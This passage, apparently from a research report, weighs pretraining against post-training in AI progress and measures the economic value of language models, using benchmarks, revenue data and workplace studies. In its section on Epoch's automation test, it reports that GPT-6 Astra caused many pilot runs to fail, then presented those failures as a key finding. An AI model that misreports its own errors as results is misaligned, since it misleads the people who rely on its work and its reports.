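| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
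| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

The scores of OpenAI's three models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904 differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability, not its maximum.

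Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. One can express the size of this gap in terms of loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length before answering, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a model without long reasoning would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's 149 points, a reduction from GPT-4o more than twice as large as GPT-4.5's. But the rate comes from a single pair of models and may not stay constant.

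A single index also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the public index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may raise a model's score on an index made largely of such problems more than it improves the model's usefulness elsewhere.

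### From points to compute

To turn a gap in points into a compute-equivalent gain, we have to know how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute buys. Call this slope $s$. If the score rises by $s$ for every factor of ten, a gap of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a gain of

$$G = 10^{\,\Delta/s}$$

Neither company has published such a slope, so any value is an assumption, but GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate. When it came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each half step in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. If GPT-4o can stand in for GPT-4, that tenfold increase came with a gain of 10 points. This estimate may be too low because GPT-4o had better training than the original GPT-4, or too high because GPT-4.5 probably had better post-training than GPT-4o.

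| Gap | Points | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 15 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 1,260 | 35 | 11 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 | 25,000 | 160 | 29 | 13 |

With a slope of 10, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to multiplying GPT-4o's pretraining compute by about 35. Halving the slope squares that multiple, and doubling it takes the square root, so a compute-equivalent gain tells us very little unless the slope is reported with it. I put more weight on the order of the rows than on any number in them.

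### What else is in the gap

Very little of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 can be due to RLHF. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on human preferences before it made o1, so the effect of that training mostly cancels out in the comparison. RLHF would have little effect on the index anyway. It barely changed GPT-4's average on exam questions, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, or almost no gain. Most of the benchmarks don't measure what people liked about the result, such as answers in the right form and a tolerable tone.

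The reinforcement learning that separates o1 from GPT-4o mainly trained o1 to reason at length, which introduces a second confounder. o1 generates many more tokens per question, so part of its lead comes from extra compute that must be paid for with each use. Davidson and colleagues separated running costs from one-time costs for this reason, but a single capability score combines the gains from both.

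Of the 10 points gained across the three Claude models, 7 came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended thinking mode. The step from 3.5 to 3.6 involved no such mode and added 3 points, or a gain of about 2 with a slope of 10. This is a cleaner estimate of what better post-training can do without longer reasoning, but it is small enough that errors in the index could account for a good part of it.

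Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal base models either. A model could improve at chemistry without getting better at predicting OpenAI's code. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage of code has 250 tokens and an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. A new tokenizer that divides the same passage into 230 longer tokens would give an equally good model an average loss of 0.98. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This problem shouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because OpenAI's public software lists the same tokenizer for all three.

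### Ten thousand times the training

Even if reinforcement learning produced most of the gap, more of it might not produce another gap as large. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), using two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. They plotted accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for reinforcement learning and the other for reasoning at the time of use. Using a hundred times more compute for reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%.

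On a logarithmic scale, performance rises roughly half as steeply with more reinforcement learning as with more reasoning. Half the slope means the required increase is squared, so matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning takes about $100^2$, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning compute at first because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by 100 raises the total training bill by about 10%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by another 100 raises the total about fifty-fold. Ord concluded that the period of cheap increases was nearly over and that further progress would depend more on reasoning at the time of use, which costs money with every request.

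One exam is weak evidence for a general rate of exchange between training compute and inference compute. Training also happens only once, so using a lot of extra compute there to save a little on each answer may still be worthwhile for a model that answers billions of questions. Ord recognises that the two kinds of compute are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning enables a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. A chart that holds one fixed while the other grows therefore leaves out some of the benefit of raising both.

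Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of the training curve directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and found that the success rate $R$ on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of $R_0 = 20\%$, $A = 60\%$ and $B = 1$, the success rate is 24% at a tenth of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, 40% at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 56% at ten times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. The next tenfold increase in compute adds only 3 percentage points.

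The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI's chart for o1 came from that stretch, Ord's estimate overstates the gain from 10,000 times more training with the same recipe. But recipes change, and Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices move the ceiling, though many mainly affect how quickly a model approaches it. With their best recipe, they could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages.

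A larger model also had a higher performance ceiling, and it passed the best performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with about a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. So pretraining and post-training are partly complements. A compute-equivalent gain does not capture this because it treats one as a substitute for the other.

### How companies divide their compute

For InstructGPT, post-training took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's published figures show that this share grew with checkable rewards. Pretraining its V3 model took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, and the original post-training took about 5,000, or 0.2% as much. Turning the same base model into R1, including the R1-Zero experiment, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5%. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. xAI's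 launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 had already shown about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Almost all of this growth came from reasoning and agent tasks, which a program can grade.

These shares show where companies expected the next unit of compute to help most, not how much each stage contributed. A stage that uses 5% of the compute may produce half of an improvement if nobody had invested in it for a long time. The leading American companies seldom publish the split, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things, including compute allocation.

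GPT-5 is a clear case of a company choosing post-training over scale. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. In this account, post-training offered better returns at the time, but OpenAI was under competitive pressure and couldn't quickly prepare enough of it for a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied a lot of post-training to a smaller model. A smaller model helps because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many answers, and a model a tenth as large can write about ten times as many with the same compute. Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute.

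### A sharp fall in loss

OpenAI's curve supports both parts of that account. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and still about 0.90 for o3, more than two years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz observes that little changed in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

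Cotra and colleagues, writing for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The earlier rate averages over very uneven progress, since the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by more than that rate would in three and a half years.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the curve as confirmation that pretraining kept producing gains while reinforcement learning got the attention. He says a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its access to that knowledge from post-training. Pachocki's figures also suggest that some achievements needed a better base model. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Models at 0.90 had not produced them, despite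 heavy reinforcement learning. But the model at 0.76 also had newer post-training, so the results can't be attributed to its lower loss alone.

The reason for the sudden fall is disputed. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's view, the company fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. If so, the new rate may not last. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there was little test data.

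Better algorithms and data can also lower the loss at a given level of compute, so some of what looks like a gain from scale is a gain from more efficient pretraining. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. That limit is about 300 times what GPT-3 took, but far less than outsiders had assumed.

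### Splitting the progress

Open models allow a more direct estimate of how much progress comes from each side, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date:

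$$\text{score} = a + b\,(\text{loss}) + c\,(\text{release date})$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly rise in scores among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the yearly gain remained with loss held fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the slope from pretraining compute is again 10 points per factor of ten, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 5 every year.

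Ivanov's measurements avoid two of the problems with OpenAI's curve. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers. A critic had objected that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test that uses code, but Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other material.

The 6.9 points cover everything that improved over time apart from the base model's loss. That includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on answers from stronger models, and longer reasoning, and the equation can't separate their effects. All 19 models are reasoning models from a period when reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was new and growing fast. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

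For closed models, the only evidence is timing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI did not release o1 until September. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores had started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asked whether it was the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, reaching Anthropic later.

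The loss of OpenAI's models started falling much faster in 2026, but capability indices show no matching change. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A base model could then improve quickly while the finished system, which depends on both the base model and this benefit, improves at its usual pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its regular reports.

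## 2023 to 2026: from trained behaviour to revenue, use and output at work

A business that pays for a language model wants finished work, such as a spreadsheet in the layout it specified or a refund entered in the right database. It also wants to know how often the model will get such tasks wrong. Most of the knowledge these tasks require comes from pretraining, but without post-training a buyer would get little use out of it.

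*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of such work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for something like a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional.

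These judgments have the same form as the comparisons in RLHF, though each one took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers had. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks.

The reasons for the losses explain why post-training matters to buyers. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't supply it. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. Some of its formatting errors could be fixed without training, because it could already inspect its work but seldom did so unprompted. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, along with other checks, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

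### The cost of checking

Someone has to review what a model produces, and this can take longer than the model saves. Suppose an expert has a model attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the task without help if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

Here $M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ is the review time, $H$ is how long the professional would need alone, and $w$ is the model's win rate. $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109.

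| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone, relative to the expert | Speed of the expert using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o finishes a task in just over a minute, but an expert who reviews all its work and redoes the 87.5% that falls short needs 464 minutes per task, an hour more than without the model. The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%, below which even a free model isn't worth using in this way. Each percentage point above that saves about four minutes per task.

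Time spent on review also limits the benefit of a very good model. Even if GPT-5 never failed, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing would still take 109 minutes.

The calculation counts the professional's full working time for every task the model loses, which understates the model's usefulness, because graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work as usable but weaker than the professional's. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Graders put about 3% of GPT-5's losses in this category, or roughly 2% of everything it produced. A company that can't tell which outputs contain these errors has to keep checking all of them.

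The rows for GPT-4o and o3 also help show the value of post-training. OpenAI measured almost the same pretraining loss for both models, yet o3's win rate was nearly three times as high. With that higher win rate, o3 saved experts some time, whereas GPT-4o slowed them down. Equal loss doesn't guarantee that the base models were equally good, but the comparison is still fairly good evidence that post-training can determine whether a model is worth buying.

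It is poor evidence for RLHF in particular, which GPT-4o had already gone through when it scored 12.5%.

### Later models and harder work

Scores on GDPval rose quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5 and its output needed as much review, an expert using it would be about 2.3 times as fast as one working alone.

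OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company attributes the model's progress at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional tests in the announcement, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. OpenAI had also improved the pretraining, so the 23-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the targeted training.

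A high GDPval score doesn't mean a model can take over a job. GDPval's prompts contain nearly everything the worker needs to know, but managers' instructions rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

Models score much lower on some other tests. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis, and measures the share on which a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so the gap must come largely from the kind of work each one tests.

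Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments to AI developers, had physicians, lawyers, insurance adjusters and others write and grade 100 tasks based on long documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on them. Surge has an interest in showing that models still need expert help, but OpenAI reported this score.

Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

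Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Catching the mistake would have required someone who knew the subject, and the fluent write-up wouldn't have helped.

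In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

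A model that meets 82% of the criteria may still finish few tasks. If a report has to meet ten independent criteria and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, only 14% of its reports will be acceptable. Real criteria aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher. A steady rise in quality may therefore bring little economic benefit for a while, then a great deal once a model starts to finish whole tasks. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually draws an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

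### Seventeen billion dollars in a quarter

Companies have found enough uses for these imperfect models to spend a great deal on them. Anthropic plans to list its shares on Nasdaq, which requires it to publish its accounts. It submitted Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Fortune (2026) give its quarterly revenue:

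| Quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice. It also put the cost of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million, which suggests that its customers could switch to other suppliers.

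OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. Fortune puts its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May 2026. The two companies may calculate run rate differently, so these figures don't show which company had more revenue. OpenAI has far more individual users than Anthropic. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 800 million that October, according to OpenAI.

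These sums are far larger than the $10 billion that Oliver Habryka once guessed ChatGPT had added to AI investment, but they don't settle his argument with Paul Christiano. Both companies' main products have gone through every stage of training, and neither company sells a version without RLHF to the same customers at the same price. Revenue reflects demand for the finished product, so it can't show how much less customers would have paid if one stage had been missing.

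### What people ask for

A better clue to the value of human preferences is what people actually use the models for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities used automatic classifiers to sort about a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. One can compare their categories, roughly, with those of the customers' prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model:

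| Kind of request | InstructGPT prompts | ChatGPT messages, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, rewriting and summarising | 56% | 24% |
| Questions and information | 15% | 24% |
| Ideas, advice and teaching | 11% | 29% |

The InstructGPT figure in the last row covers only brainstorming, because OpenAI had no separate category for advice. OpenAI probably counted some requests for advice as questions or chat.

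People had moved from having ChatGPT write text for them towards asking it for guidance. About two thirds of the writing requests asked it to change a text the user had supplied. But most of what people wanted in 2025 still resembled the material on which OpenAI first used RLHF for a commercial product, and was hard for a program to grade.

Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and mathematics was also a small share. Measured by messages, the gains from checkable rewards therefore apply directly to a small part of what consumers do with ChatGPT. Games and role-play accounted for 0.4%, although role-play alone had supported a business as large as Character.AI's.

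Messages are a poor guide to revenue, though. The study left out business accounts and software that calls OpenAI's models directly, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. People on the free plan pay nothing, while a company may pay for a coding agent that runs all day. Fortune attributes much of Anthropic's growth to professionals who use its models for tasks such as coding. Developers can use unit tests to train models for coding.

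In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect this concentration to last. They think the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the strongest models pay off most, such as chip design, software and finance, rather than from the whole economy. They therefore think it is a mistake to choose test tasks by each industry's share of GDP, as GDPval does. The best model scored 12% on their benchmark, so much of that revenue would have to come from tasks models can't yet do.

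Training on human preferences may matter most for the most common uses of language models, and training on checkable rewards for the uses that customers spend the most on. A coding agent needs both, because it has to understand a vague request and explain what it has done as well as write code that works. The evidence suggests that models succeed commercially in different ways and for different reasons.

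### The people who supply the judgments

Demand for human judgment has grown along with the models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could get 5,000 comparisons for about $36. On GDPval, a single review cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across all 220 tasks. At $86 each, testing one model costs about $170,000. The actual figure may be higher, since the typical expert in the study probably earns more than the median.

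Several companies specialise in finding these people. Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers, had revenue of $870 million in 2024, and Surge AI had more than $1 billion, according to Reuters in July 2025. Mercor, which began by matching job applicants with employers, recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to train models. TechCrunch put its annualised revenue at about $450 million in September 2025. A month later, Mercor said it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average.

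In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. A supplier of training data learns which skills its customers are trying to improve, and Google and OpenAI didn't want a competitor to own part of that supplier. Their reaction suggests that they saw their choice of training tasks as a commercial secret.

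None of these revenue figures measures spending on RLHF alone, because the same companies sell demonstrations for SFT and questions for testing models, and Scale also labels images and works for governments. Preference labels have also become a smaller part of what experts are hired to produce.

The costs on GDPval help explain the change. When a lawyer compares two contracts, the developer gets one judgment, which becomes less useful as the model improves and its contracts change. If the lawyer writes a rubric instead, as doctors did for HealthBench, an automatic judge can apply it to thousands of attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader for GDPval, but they don't consider it a full substitute for experts. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other.

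Developers can reuse a simulated workplace in the same way, and designing one also takes someone who knows the job. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

Most of this work falls outside RLHF in the strict sense, but the business still depends on human judgment.

### Customer support

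*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of a language model in the workplace. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The tool, based on a version of GPT, monitored customer chats and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had tuned it on past support conversations, then trained it to favour replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, in a process the study likens to the one used for InstructGPT.

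The company staggered the tool's rollout, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting. Only a small trial at the start was randomised, although people often call the study a field experiment. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

Less experienced workers gained the most. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the tool had learned how the best workers handle customers and passed this on to the others. Workers who already handled customers this way had little to learn from it. Preference training has a similar effect on a model, making the better answers it can already give more common.

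The 15% is the effect of the whole tool, including the base model, the tuning on support chats, the training on preferred replies and the software that displayed the suggestions. The company didn't test a version without the preference training, which might have done nearly as well or might have written replies so tactless that nobody used them.

### More code, slightly more software

Programming provides the most detailed evidence of what happens after a model speeds up one part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo didn't rise.

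That is good news about quality, but the doubling is hard to interpret. The company had made output a target, which developers can meet by splitting one change into two. They may also have worked harder. And a pull request is only a step towards a product that customers buy.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that, in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

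The first two numbers can both be right if coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and everything else, such as planning and testing, takes the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, a release takes

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of the time it used to, so a team can make 30% more of them. The 36% is an invented figure that happens to fit, and 180% was the highest increase in the study, not the average. But the calculation shows how a large improvement in one task can turn into a modest one in the final product. GDPval's review time has the same effect.

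Downloads also depend on demand, and a team that releases 30% more software doesn't automatically have 30% more customers. If the extra programs mostly compete for the same people's attention, a large gain in productivity could bring little gain in revenue.

### Many users, few reported profits

AI use is common but often light. A quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing companies, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

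The Census Bureau counts a large company with thousands of users as a single business, while Gallup surveys individuals, who may use a chatbot their employer never bought. Regular use has grown quickly, with Stewart (2026) reporting in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

AI's effect on profits has been slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Companies that already benefited may now benefit more, which this share wouldn't show. The figure also relies on managers' impressions, and AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes profits in a year. Still, even a small effect would have counted, and nearly two thirds of companies didn't report one.

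Hong and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these figures. If a person still has to find and fix a model's mistakes, the company saves some time but can't reorganise the job around the model. The support workers gained from their tool even though its suggestions were often wrong or unhelpful, because a short reply takes seconds to check. A model that writes a 20-page report with one serious error is much harder to use.

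### From the base model to the economy

RLHF can affect output at work only through a chain of other things. It changes how a base model behaves, and a company builds a product around the result. People then have to adopt the product, and it has to improve what they produce. Researchers have measured some of these links:

| Link | Measured effect | What the measurement leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
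| Base model to post-trained model | Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version 73% of the time | Reinforcement learning and more realistic prompts |
| Post-trained model to product | Instructions to check its files raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, according to Patwardhan and colleagues | The instructions and the training that made GPT-5 able to follow them |
| Product to adoption | None | Quality, price, publicity and convenience |
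| Adoption to output | 15% more problems resolved an hour in customer support | Every stage of training, and the software around the model |

The first link has by far the most evidence, and it is the only one for which anyone has even roughly separated the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. The third link has no controlled measurement because OpenAI never offered the public a version of ChatGPT without RLHF.

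Multiplying these numbers together would not fill the gap, because a 73% preference among labellers does not translate into sales at a fixed rate, and a study of customer support is weak evidence about law firms. The value of a training stage also depends on what the other stages have already achieved.

The formula for GDPval shows how much this can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three stages of training raise a model's win rate from 10% to 25%, then to 35%, then to 50%. The break-even point is about 28%, and nobody has to use a model that wastes their time:

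| Stage | Win rate afterwards | Time saved per task | Credit for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25% | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| RLHF | 35% | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 50% | 89 minutes | 61 minutes |

SFT and checkable rewards each add 15 points, but SFT gets no credit and checkable rewards get most of it. If the three gains had come in the opposite order, checkable rewards would have got no credit, RLHF would still have taken the model past the break-even point, and SFT would have got the most credit. The model and the savings would be the same in both cases. Anyone who attributes a percentage of the revenue to RLHF has to choose an order or average over all of them, and that choice can change the answer more than the data does.

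A narrower question is how much less people would produce if one stage were missing and everything else stayed the same. Its answer doesn't depend on the order, but no published study appears to have found it for RLHF. The productivity studies compare people with and without AI, or people using different finished models.

One recent pilot shows how a study could do it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the speed-up can't be attributed to either alone. But the same design could compare one model before and after a single training stage. Olmo 3's developers have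 published its intermediate versions, so outsiders could run this experiment on it today. Its preference data came from other models, however, so testing RLHF in the strict sense would first require training a version on human comparisons.

Even then, the result would cover only the last link, and only for people who had agreed to use whichever model they got. It would not show whether they would have chosen that model, paid for it and come back the next day. To measure that, a company would have to offer some of its real customers the less polished version.
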